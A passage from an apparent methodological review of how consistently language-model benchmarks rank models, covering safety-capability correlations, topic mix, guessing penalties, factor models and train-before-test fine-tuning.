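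BBQ also has two halves. In the ambiguous half, the passage doesn't contain the answer, as with Maria and John. In the unambiguous half, it does, so the questions are closer to ordinary reading comprehension. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that general capability had a correlation of 0.77 with scores on the unambiguous half and −0.37 with scores on the ambiguous half. Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy over both halves, so the unambiguous questions may account for much of the link to reasoning. But their better models barely differed on the unambiguous questions about gender and race, which would limit the influence of that half. Reporting the halves separately would show how much each contributes to the link.

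### Safety scores and general capability

Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into a single score, weighting them to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. This score captured about 71% of the variation across 26 chat models. They then calculated Spearman's rho between it and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

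| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

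About half the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. ETHICS correlated more strongly with the capability score than two capability benchmarks did with each other on average (0.675). Ren and colleagues warn that a developer could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing".

Even two ways of scoring the same answers can differ in how closely they track accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure, adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. On MMLU, models' Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with their accuracy, while calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20. Ranking models by "calibration" could therefore give almost the accuracy ranking or a largely unrelated one,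 depending on the formula.

Desai and colleagues' results partly support Ren and colleagues'. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly, in absolute value, with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts, but the average difference was only 0.04. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for general ability before comparing concepts, so it may account for some of the agreement they found.

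Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, did remove the effect of general capability in a study of a single concept, persuasiveness. They ran nine published tests on 15 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the eight tests with reliable scores, the average rho was 0.25, and correcting for noise raised it only to 0.29. When they removed the part of each ranking that general capability could predict, the average fell to 0.15. For two tests, one about subjective opinions and one about eating less meat, rho fell from 0.56 to −0.01, so general capability accounted for their apparent agreement about persuasiveness.

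Refusals, by contrast, lowered the correlations between tests. The tests originally counted refusals as failures to persuade, and excluding them raised the average rho from 0.25 to 0.34. In one test, models are told to argue for a false claim, and GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64% of its attempts. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. Counting only the attempts in which models argued for the claim raised this test's average rho with the others from −0.26 to 0.38. When refusals count as failures, a model that would be very good at manipulating people can therefore score low because it is unwilling to do so.

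The same problem affects one of Desai and colleagues' benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions they used from WMDP, and they counted each refusal as a wrong answer. A wrong answer improves the safety score because it suggests that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. The score therefore can't distinguish a model without this knowledge from one that has it but refuses to answer, and the second could still reveal it to someone who got around the refusals.

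Safety rankings agree better when the benchmarks test the same specific behaviour. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 12 models on four benchmarks covering three kinds of risk, and found no more agreement than random rankings would show. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.10, equivalent to an average rho of −0.2. But Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72, after adjusting for general knowledge, between two tests of whether models comply with harmful requests. One test gives an agent harmful tasks with several steps, and the other uses single prompts designed to get around safeguards. With only 19 models, the confidence interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97.

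## Agreement among recent reasoning, knowledge and agent benchmarks

When two recent benchmarks both test mathematics, reasoning or knowledge, they typically rank 13% to 18% of model pairs in opposite orders. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks into three groups and calculated Kendall's tau for every pair of benchmarks within a group.

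| Group | Average tau | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.74 | AIME 2024 and AMC, 0.62 | OlympiadBench and OmniMath, 0.99 |
| General reasoning | 0.70 | DROP and CommonsenseQA, 0.56 | DROP and BIG-Bench Hard, 0.85 |
| Knowledge and understanding | 0.63 | IFBench and MMLU-Pro, 0.43 | EQ-Bench and SuperGPQA, 0.80 |

The benchmarks in the last group test different abilities. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA test academic knowledge, IFEval and IFBench test instruction following, and EQ-Bench tests emotional intelligence. The agreement of 0.43 is between an instruction-following test and a knowledge test, so it is weak evidence that either is flawed.

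AIME 2024, a competition exam for American high school students, agrees least with the other mathematics benchmarks, with taus of 0.62 to 0.71. This is probably partly because it is short. Its scores move in steps of 3.3 points, which implies 30 questions, so a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 9 points. Three of the 11 models tied with five right answers each.

At least one reversal looks too large to be noise. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B beat Qwen2.5-72B on AIME by 53.3% to 16.7%, but lost on MATH-500 by 74.6% to 83.4%. Each gap is more than three standard errors if the two models' mistakes are unrelated. The DeepSeek model also led on OlympiadBench and OmniMath and trailed on AMC. The models generally scored higher on MATH-500 and AMC than on the other three benchmarks, so the DeepSeek model may be better than the Qwen model at hard problems and worse at easier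 ones. The taus suggest a similar division, at 0.88 between MATH-500 and AMC and 0.99 between OlympiadBench and OmniMath, but only 0.70 to 0.75 across the two pairs.

All these taus are rough estimates. The 95% confidence interval for a benchmark's average tau with its group runs from 0.39 to 0.88 for AIME and from 0.21 to 0.85 for MMLU-Pro. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because three of the four model families are related through DeepSeek's distilled models, which started out as Qwen models.

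Some of the taus that Qian and colleagues report don't match their published scores. They report a tau of 0.69 between MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, but in the published scores the two benchmarks order 54 of the 55 pairs of models the same way, which gives a tau of 0.96. The lower figure may include three base models (models not trained to follow instructions) that the researchers also tested but whose scores on each benchmark they didn't list. If so, including these three unusual models reduced near-perfect agreement to moderate agreement.

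Qian and colleagues compared benchmarks only within groups, which can't show discriminant validity, but their scores for the 11 models can also be used to compare benchmarks across groups. MMLU-Pro has an average tau of 0.85 with the rest of its group, 0.80 with the reasoning benchmarks and 0.44 with the mathematics benchmarks. The mathematics benchmarks have an average tau of 0.73 with each other. MMLU-Pro agrees better with CommonsenseQA, a reasoning benchmark (0.89), than with IFEval from its own group (0.77). In these models, mathematics looks like a distinct ability, while knowledge and reasoning are as hard to tell apart as they were in Desai and colleagues' study.

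### Rankings on retrieved questions

People usually choose a model for a purpose narrower than "reasoning". *BenchBrowser* describes a search tool that takes a purpose, such as "writing programs", and retrieves relevant questions from more than 20 collections of benchmarks. To test convergent validity, its developers compared how eight models ranked on the retrieved questions and on a benchmark designed for the same purpose. They kept only purposes for which human raters found the retrieved questions at least partly relevant.

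A short list of questions gives a noisy ranking, so some disagreement is inevitable. The developers estimated how much to expect from sampling alone:

1. Draw as many questions from the dedicated benchmark as the tool retrieved, and calculate tau between the rankings on these two short lists. The average over 50 draws is τ_ret.
2. Draw the same number again, and calculate tau between the ranking on this short list and the ranking on the whole dedicated benchmark. The average is τ_gold.
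3. Subtract to get the divergence, Δ = τ_gold − τ_ret.

If Δ is near zero, the retrieved questions preserve the ranking about as well as a random sample of the dedicated benchmark. But the comparison is slightly biased against the retrieved questions, because τ_ret involves two noisy short lists and τ_gold only one. The developers therefore also compared pairs of short lists from the dedicated benchmark. For most purposes, the resulting τ values were close to τ_gold, so the extra noise doesn't explain the large divergences.

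Δ varied widely between purposes, and τ_ret was near zero or negative for some. On questions about Hinduism, the models that did best on a multiple-choice knowledge test ranked near the bottom on passage-completion questions. The developers attribute such reversals to differences in format and scoring, different ideas of the skill, and the difference between recall and application. Under "solving puzzles", for instance, a model has to count coloured objects on a desk in one question and help with a crossword in another.

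The size of these divergences is uncertain. The developers wrote five versions of each search query and scored each model on the version whose questions it answered best. Two models could therefore be scored on different questions, which might reverse their order even if the benchmarks would otherwise rank them the same way. The eight models were also fairly similar in size (4 to 14 billion parameters), and rankings of similar models are less stable.

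### Public and hidden tests of agents

For agents, there is less evidence on whether rankings carry over to new tasks. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argue that people should judge an agent benchmark by its predictive validity, meaning how well its ranking predicts the ranking on tasks it does not include. They cite two correlations between public and hidden tests, 0.69 for planning and −0.13 for execution.

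Both figures come from *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026), which analyses a competition to build agents for maintaining industrial equipment, such as chillers. Every team used the same language model, Llama 3 70B. In the planning track, teams changed the planning prompt, and in the execution track they changed the code that carries out the plan. The correlations therefore concern rankings of prompts and code, not of language models. Each track had 11 public tasks and 11 hidden ones, and the hidden tasks involved new types of equipment.

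| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Distinct public scores | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54% | 55% |
| Average hidden score | 43% | 53% |
| Spearman's rho | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| Approximate 95% interval | 0.36 to 0.87 | −0.64 to 0.45 |

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* gives the interval for execution. The standard approximation for correlations reproduces it and also gives the interval for planning. The analysis of the competition concludes that public execution scores carry no signal about hidden ones. That is too strong for 13 teams, because the data are compatible with a moderate positive correlation or a fairly strong negative one. The later paper calls the execution result only suggestive.

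With only eleven tasks, each is worth 9 points, and a team that succeeds on six has a standard error of about 15 points. If the teams' true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, each test's reliability would be about 0.3, so even if the true scores correlated perfectly, the observed correlation would be only about 0.3. Luck could easily explain why the leader on the public execution test fell from eight successes to five on the hidden test, while two other teams rose from five to seven.

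The same problem affects a threshold in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, which counts a correlation below 0.85 as support for its claim that rankings don't transfer. Noise alone can push the correlation below 0.85 when a test is short, so the threshold needs to be accompanied by an estimate of reliability. The paper proposes comparing rankings on randomly held-out tasks, unfamiliar types of equipment and reworded requests, but reports no such experiments. The comparison on randomly held-out tasks mainly tests reliability, so it would provide the missing estimate.

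The way submissions were selected may explain part of the 11-point drop in planning. Teams could make up to 50 attempts, and the organisers ran each team's best public submission on the hidden test. Picking the best of many attempts favours lucky ones, whose scores tend to fall on new tasks. The unfamiliar equipment may also have been harder.

The choice of winner also depended on a scaling mistake. The organisers meant a measure of similarity in meaning to count for 10% of each track's score, but it ran from 0 to 1 while the other components ran from 0 to 100, so it added at most 0.05 points. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped first and second place. When Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of scaling and track weights, the official winner came first in 44% of them.

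*Beyond Static Leaderboards* also cites rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 among six other agent benchmarks, from a study of general-purpose agents. Those benchmarks cover quite different kinds of work, so a low correlation between two of them may simply mean that they require different skills.

### The mix of topics

Two benchmarks of the same subject can rank models differently because they cover its topics in different proportions. Suppose model A answers 90% of biology questions and 60% of physics questions correctly, while model B answers 80% and 75%. On a science test that is 70% biology and 30% physics, A scores 81% and B scores 78.5%, but on an even split B scores higher, with 77.5% to A's 75%. A leads by 10 points on biology and trails by 15 on physics, so it ranks higher whenever biology makes up more than 60% of the test.

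Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, developed a measure called Harmony to detect benchmarks whose scores depend heavily on a few topics. They found, for example, that biology dominates ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, at the expense of physics, chemistry and geography. The method groups questions for which a model makes similar predictions. For each group i, let w_i be its share of the questions and a_i the model's accuracy on it. With μ as the model's overall accuracy and b as a scale for the gaps,

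K_i = exp(−((a_i − μ) / b)²)

p_i = w_i K_i / Σ w_j K_j

Harmony = −Σ p_i log p_i / log k,

where k is the number of groups. K_i shrinks as a group's accuracy moves away from the overall accuracy. Harmony is 1 when all groups count equally and close to 0 when one group accounts for nearly everything.

Harmony is less sensitive to gaps in accuracy than its purpose suggests. Uzunoğlu and colleagues set b from the typical spread of the same model's accuracies, so b shrinks along with the gaps, down to a small minimum. On the science test with 70% biology, Harmony is 0.66 for both models, although model A scores 30 points higher in biology than in physics and model B only 5 points higher. Harmony is therefore better at detecting an oversized topic, or one topic that stands out from several others, than at showing how uneven a model's abilities are.

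Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested whether the mix of questions affects scores by removing questions that were very similar to others. Accuracy changed significantly on benchmarks with low Harmony and hardly at all on those with high Harmony. But they removed up to half the questions from the low-Harmony benchmarks and as few as 5% from the high-Harmony ones, so we would expect accuracy to change more on the low-Harmony ones. The experiment also didn't measure changes in rankings.

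*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes a collection of 54 benchmarks in which a program labels each question by subject and skill. Among 15 models, 29.5% of the 105 pairs reversed order between science questions and questions about art and sports, equivalent to a tau of about 0.41. Models with similar overall scores often differed more within a subject. Among pairs within 5 points of each other overall, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, but the typical gap within a subject was 4.7 points.

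Some of these reversals may not be due to subject. The questions on each subject came from different benchmarks, so their formats may also have differed, and the program labelled the subject correctly only 87% of the time in checks. Still, the mix of subjects varies enough between well-known benchmarks to matter. Humanities and social science questions make up about a quarter of Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) but more than half of MMLU. The Korean version of MMLU is 76% science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so a model's lead on the English version may not carry over even if the model is equally fluent in both languages.

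### Willingness to guess

Knowledge tests also differ in how they score wrong answers. If a test counts only right answers, a model loses nothing by guessing. If the test subtracts points for errors, a more cautious model can rank above one that knows more. Similarly, a cautious coreference model can move up the ranking when annotators mark fewer kinds of mention.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how readily models guess on AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test that lets them decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which the model guessed instead of declining. The rate therefore doesn't show which model knows most.

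If a model answers a share c of the questions correctly and guesses wrongly on a share g of the rest, its score after subtracting errors is

c − g(1 − c).

Suppose, using invented figures, that model A answers 50% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest. It then gets 29.5% of all questions wrong, for a net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong) of 20.5. Model B answers 42% correctly and guesses wrong on 4% of the rest, so it gets 2.3% wrong and its net score is 39.7. Model A leads by 8 points on accuracy, but subtracting wrong answers puts model B ahead by 19.

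A smaller penalty would also reverse the ranking. Model A gives about 27 more wrong answers per 100 questions than model B, so model B overtakes it once the penalty exceeds about 0.3 points per error. The right penalty depends on how the model is used. A wrong answer may matter little to someone looking for ideas to check later, but a nurse looking up a dose could do serious harm with one. A single ranking can't suit both users, but separate figures for accuracy and guessing would let each choose a penalty.

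Some tests don't allow a model to decline to answer. On the multiple-choice tasks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Kearns explains, the software takes whichever option the model assigns the highest probability. Such a test could rank the same models differently from one that penalises errors, even if both covered the same facts.

### General ability and model size

Differences in topics and guessing can reverse a ranking, but a cause common to many benchmarks can also make them agree more than their subjects alone would. A latent factor model is a way of separating such a cause from more specific abilities. For each language model,

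x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of its scores on p benchmarks, and f is a shorter list of k hidden abilities, called factors. L is a p-by-k table of loadings, which measure how strongly each benchmark is linked to each factor. The last term, e, covers noise and anything specific to one benchmark. Researchers observe only x, and estimate the loadings from how scores vary together across many models. If two benchmarks both measure mathematics, they should have high loadings on the same factor (convergent validity), and benchmarks of other abilities should have lower loadings on it (discriminant validity).

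Suppose every benchmark has a loading of 0.8 on a general factor and 0.4 on a factor for its own subject. If the factors are uncorrelated and all the variables have a variance of 1, the correlation between two benchmarks is the sum of the products of their loadings on the factors they share. Two mathematics benchmarks then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.80, and a mathematics benchmark and a reading benchmark correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The mathematics factor contributes only 0.16 of the 0.80, so a high correlation between two mathematics benchmarks is not by itself strong evidence of a shared mathematical ability.

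The general factor might mostly reflect model size. If it depended only on the number of parameters, it would disappear among models of equal size. The correlation between the two mathematics benchmarks would then fall to 0.16 / 0.36, or 0.44, and the correlation between mathematics and reading to zero.

Earlier factor analyses give some reason to suspect this. In one study of 591 models that Kearns reviews, a single factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores, with an average loading of 0.81. In Burnell and colleagues' study, one of the three factors correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. Kearns argues that researchers who leave size out of their statistical model can mistake its effect for an ability.

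To avoid this, Kearns includes size as an influence on the factors. If n is the number of parameters, the model's abilities are

f = w log n + ε,

where w gives the rate at which each ability grows with the logarithm of size, and ε is the part of the abilities that size doesn't predict. Scores still depend on f and e as before. Kearns also transforms the scores, because a multiple-choice score rarely falls far below what guessing would achieve and can't exceed 100%. If c is the score expected from guessing, the main part of the transformation is log((x − c) / (1 − x)). It stretches the scale near both limits, so that a straight line can describe the effect of size.

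Kearns fitted this statistical model to 4,395 language models' results on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. It fitted the data better than an ordinary factor model after allowing for complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting better than a method that derives abilities from scores without allowing for measurement error. These results support treating size separately, but they don't show that size causes the agreement. In the study of 591 models, size explained only about a quarter of the variation in the general factor. The rest could reflect the amount and quality of training data, which often improve with size but can also improve without it.

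Ranking the 11 models in *Benchmark²* by number of parameters gives a tau of 0.85 with MMLU-Pro, as high as MMLU-Pro's average tau with the other benchmarks in its group. Size could therefore account for much of that agreement. For MATH-500, the tau with size is only 0.36, and the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by 72.2% to 68.2%. The agreement among mathematics benchmarks is therefore unlikely to come mainly from size, though it might come from how much each developer trained its models on mathematics.

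Qian and colleagues also build model size into their measure of benchmark quality. The measure penalizes a question when a smaller model answers it correctly and a larger model from the same family doesn't. They recommend keeping about 35% of the questions, chosen partly by this rule. The shorter benchmarks produced nearly the same ranking as the full ones, with a tau of 0.93. But some of the rejected questions may test something that larger models really are worse at, and removing them would make a benchmark's rankings follow model size more closely.

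When two benchmarks agree because larger models usually do better on both, their agreement is still useful to someone choosing between a small model and a large one. It helps much less with two models of similar size, since their order depends on specific abilities and noise.

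## Giving every model the same preparation before the test

Two models of similar size may rank in a different order on different benchmarks because one was prepared for one of the tests. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" to mean any training choice that draws on knowledge of the test. Unlike contamination, it does not require the model to have seen any of the test's questions. For example, the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of its training text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of training data partly by checking which mixes did well on benchmarks.

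Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept these practices and doubt that anyone could reliably detect or forbid them. They compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and athletes came to see it as a good way to train. The equivalent for language models is to give every model the same practice before testing it.

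### The lead of newer models

They tested 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, and compared models from before and after November 2023, around the time that developers began to report such practices. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted the formula

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is a model's accuracy, C is the amount of computation in its training, N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. An older model's accuracy stays at r until log C reaches c, then rises at the rate α. The average lead of newer models over older ones with the same computation is θ, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

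Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data for each benchmark. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell almost to zero on both. Models also moved an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking and 7.7 in the GSM8K ranking, where one model moved 21 places.

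Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so this result alone doesn't show that practice caused their lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got better evidence by fine-tuning copies of the older models to create a similar lead on purpose. The copies led the originals by slightly more than the newer models had, and further fine-tuning of both groups removed the lead.

Changing the question format could also create or remove the newer models' lead. ARC and HellaSwag normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model isn't shown the possible answers side by side and the software picks the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead in this format. When the researchers listed the options under each question, as MMLU does, a lead about as large as the one on MMLU appeared. Switching MMLU to the cloze format made its lead disappear. The questions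 stayed the same, so memorisation is an unlikely cause. The newer models seem to have been better mainly at multiple choice, which is a method effect.

But practice may not explain the whole lead. On GSM8K, the estimated lead after fine-tuning has a standard error of 3.2 points, so a real difference of about 6 points in either direction is still possible. Newer models also kept a significant lead on two other tests, with fine-tuning reducing it by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest MATH problems. The practice questions may have been a poor match for MMLU-Pro, since most had four options and MMLU-Pro has ten. Cutting MMLU-Pro to four options reduced the remaining lead from 2.4 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant.

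### Train-before-test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, asked whether equal preparation would make benchmarks agree. They used 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks. They first tested the models as released (direct evaluation), then gave each model the same benchmark-specific fine-tuning before testing it again (train-before-test). Concurrence studies had already trained older methods separately on each benchmark, but these models arrived with very different training behind them. For each model and benchmark, the procedure was as follows:

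1. Take up to 50,000 training examples from the benchmark, and set aside up to 1,000 others for validation.
2. Fine-tune the model for five passes through the training examples, at each of three learning rates (which control how much each step changes the model).
3. Keep the checkpoint, or saved version, that does best on the validation examples.
4. Test that checkpoint on up to 10,000 test questions, with no worked examples in the prompt.

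Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned 61 models for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then ranked the 61 models on each benchmark and calculated Kendall's tau for all 276 pairs of benchmarks.

The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in opposite orders fell from 24% to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Both exceptions involve Social-IQA, a test of common sense about social situations. Its tau fell from 0.74 to 0.67 with MathQA and from 0.72 to 0.59 with CommonsenseQA. The second drop is awkward because Zhang and colleagues put Social-IQA and CommonsenseQA in the same category.

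Agreement improved most for NQ-Open, which asks for short factual answers. Its average tau with the other 23 benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Under direct evaluation, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 ranked 50th on NQ-Open, one place below a GPT-2 model with 335 million parameters. After fine-tuning, Qwen ranked 14th. It almost certainly had at least as much factual knowledge as GPT-2, so its low score under direct evaluation probably had more to do with the wording of its answers.

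If answer format is part of the problem, a few examples in the prompt should help even without fine-tuning. With five examples, NQ-Open's average tau under direct evaluation rose to 0.44, and the average for all benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.61. That is more than a third of the improvement from fine-tuning.

Noise from small test sets doesn't explain the improvement. Among benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions, the average tau rose from 0.51 to 0.80. When Zhang and colleagues counted models as tied unless their scores differed significantly, it rose from 0.58 to 0.77.

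The choice of benchmarks could have influenced the result in either direction. Zhang and colleagues dropped five benchmarks because more than a fifth of the models didn't improve on them after fine-tuning, which probably favours train-before-test. They also dropped one whose direct ranking correlated negatively with nearly all the others, which makes direct evaluation look better.

### Agreement within and between abilities

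Higher overall agreement is not evidence of discriminant validity, so the table separates agreement within each of Zhang and colleagues' six categories from agreement between categories. The values are average taus calculated from their results. "Same" means pairs of benchmarks within the category, and "other" means pairs with one benchmark in the category and one outside it.

| Category | Direct: same | Direct: other | After fine-tuning: same | After fine-tuning: other |
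|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Question answering | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Physics, biology and chemistry | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Medicine | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| All pairs | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

(Zhang and colleagues give the direct figure for language understanding as 0.52 in one sentence and 0.54 elsewhere. The separate pairs average 0.54.)

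Fine-tuning raised agreement between categories more than agreement within them, so the gap shrank from 0.07 to 0.02. For example, WiC tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, which has little to do with mathematics, but its tau with MathQA rose from 0.39 to 0.80. The higher agreement within categories is therefore weak evidence that benchmarks in the same category measure an ability specific to that category.

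Mathematics is an exception, and a fairly convincing one because its two benchmarks use different formats. Models choose from a list of answers in MathQA but write their own in GSM8K. Before fine-tuning, MathQA agreed less with GSM8K (0.55) than with the 21 benchmarks on other subjects that also supply the possible answers (0.63 on average). After fine-tuning, it agreed more with GSM8K (0.84) than with those 21 benchmarks (0.76 on average). GSM8K had a tau of only 0.62 with NQ-Open, the one other benchmark that requires written answers. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, sharing a subject now mattered more than sharing a format. But this is a single pair of benchmarks, and MathQA agreed just as well with CommonsenseQA (0.85).

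### One component, and what it might be

Zhang and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. That combination captured 70% of the variance under direct evaluation and 86% after fine-tuning. Among the 26 Qwen models alone, the share rose from 74% to 93%.

They describe the resulting table of scores as "essentially rank one". "Rank" here means matrix rank, not a model's place on a leaderboard. If the table were exactly rank one after subtracting each benchmark's average, the scores would fit a one-factor latent model with no noise, and all the benchmarks would rank the models identically as long as every loading was positive. The average tau of 0.76 is below the 1 that identical rankings would give, so the remaining 14% of the variance matters for rankings.

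The single factor seems to reflect mostly how much computation went into training a model. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and agreement is much lower among models of similar size. For those with at least 7 but less than 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning raised the average tau only from 0.19 to 0.28, which leaves about 36% of model pairs in opposite orders. For the seven Yi models, which had similar amounts of training computation, the average tau rose only from 0.25 to 0.30.

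The average tau for the eight Pythia models rose from 0.25 to 0.88, the largest improvement in any family. Unequal practice can't explain why benchmarks ranked these models differently at first, because their developers trained all eight on the same text. A more likely reason is that they all had too little practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the Pythia models did no better than guessing on MMLU and GSM8K before fine-tuning, and the order of models that are all guessing is mostly noise.

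Train-before-test makes preparation more equal and also gives most models more of it. The experiment with copies of older models shows that unequal practice can create a false lead. Zhang and colleagues' results show that preparation accounts for much of the disagreement between benchmarks, but not how much comes from unequal preparation and how much from models that could barely attempt the test.

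Fine-tuning itself might also create the agreement, for example by making every model behave alike. Zhang and colleagues checked this by measuring how well each model predicted text from 2025, which was too recent to be in its training data. Among base models, the rankings on this measure before fine-tuning agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. So fine-tuning seems to reveal a difference that already existed between the models, though that difference may again be largely the amount of computation. Among instruction-tuned models, the average tau was only 0.51, which Zhang and colleagues expected because instruction tuning tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text.

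### Preparation without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training examples, and Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, developed a way to prepare models for them. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The method has two stages:

1. The model practises on one question with a known answer and earns a reward for getting it right. This mainly teaches it the format.
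2. It then practises on the benchmark's own questions, without the correct answers. It answers each question 32 times, and earns a reward whenever an answer matches the most common one.

The correlation between models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' result for the same two benchmarks, though the models and the correlation coefficient were different. Rankings on GSM8K and a variant of it had already agreed closely, and they still did.

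Practising on the test questions, even without the answers, could give models an unfair advantage on those questions. To check for this, Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of MATH500, a 500-question maths benchmark, and tested them on both halves. Accuracy was almost the same on the two halves.

A more serious weakness is that the second stage rewards answers that agree with the most common one, whether or not it is correct. On a benchmark of clinical diagnosis, a small Qwen model that skipped the first stage learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, and was right in 25% of cases. Including the first stage prevented this. Wang and Heckel also say that the method is unsuitable for writing code, where agreement between answers is a poor guide to whether the code works.

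Their results also raise a problem for ordinary fine-tuning. They fine-tuned one maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Preparing every model with the same dataset could therefore suit some models better than others. Because the experiment used only one model, it can't show whether the choice of dataset would change a ranking. The problem is probably smaller when the examples come from the benchmark itself, as in Zhang and colleagues' study.

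Equal preparation can greatly reduce the apparent benefit of training a model to reason. In one comparison, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model had scored 0.6% on MATH500 before reasoning training and 50.0% after it. When Wang and Heckel gave both versions the same preparation, the scores were 40.5% and 46.3%. The earlier scores came from other researchers, so differences in testing may account for some of the change. But models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, consistently outperformed the models they started from even after the same preparation.

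### Potential and released behaviour

Zhang and colleagues say that train-before-test measures a model's "potential", or how well it can do after adaptation. This is a different construct from how the model behaves as released. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records would learn more from the ranking by potential, while someone using the model as released needs the direct ranking.

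For some abilities, equal preparation would remove what the benchmark is meant to measure. If researchers fine-tuned every model to refuse the same harmful requests, scores on a refusal benchmark would show how easily the models learn to refuse. A company deciding which model to release would still need to know which one refuses without that training. The same applies to a model's tendency to guess rather than abstain.

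The researchers' recommendation has become more cautious. In the summary of an earlier version of the paper, which had the same title, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) recommended train-before-test as a "default component" of benchmarking. In the 2026 summary, they leave this out and add that direct evaluation remains useful for judging models that are ready to deploy. In both versions they propose using the two methods side by side, which seems right because the methods suit different questions.

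Practical obstacles also limit the method's use. Some companies don't make it easy to fine-tune their models, and Zhang and colleagues tested only models with publicly available weights. They also needed benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, and dropped most of those that require written answers because they take longer to run and are too hard for the smallest models. As a result, 22 of the 24 benchmarks have the model choose among given answers, and none tests agents. Fine-tuning also takes time. On GSM8K, Wang and Heckel found that fine-tuning and testing a very small model took 32 times as long as testing it directly, while their own method took 6.6 times as long.

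Differences in annotation rules are harder to deal with, because fine-tuning on a benchmark teaches a model the benchmark's rules along with its format. If PreCo and OntoNotes ranked fine-tuned coreference models in the same order, that would mean the same models were best at learning each set of rules, but the datasets would still define coreference differently.

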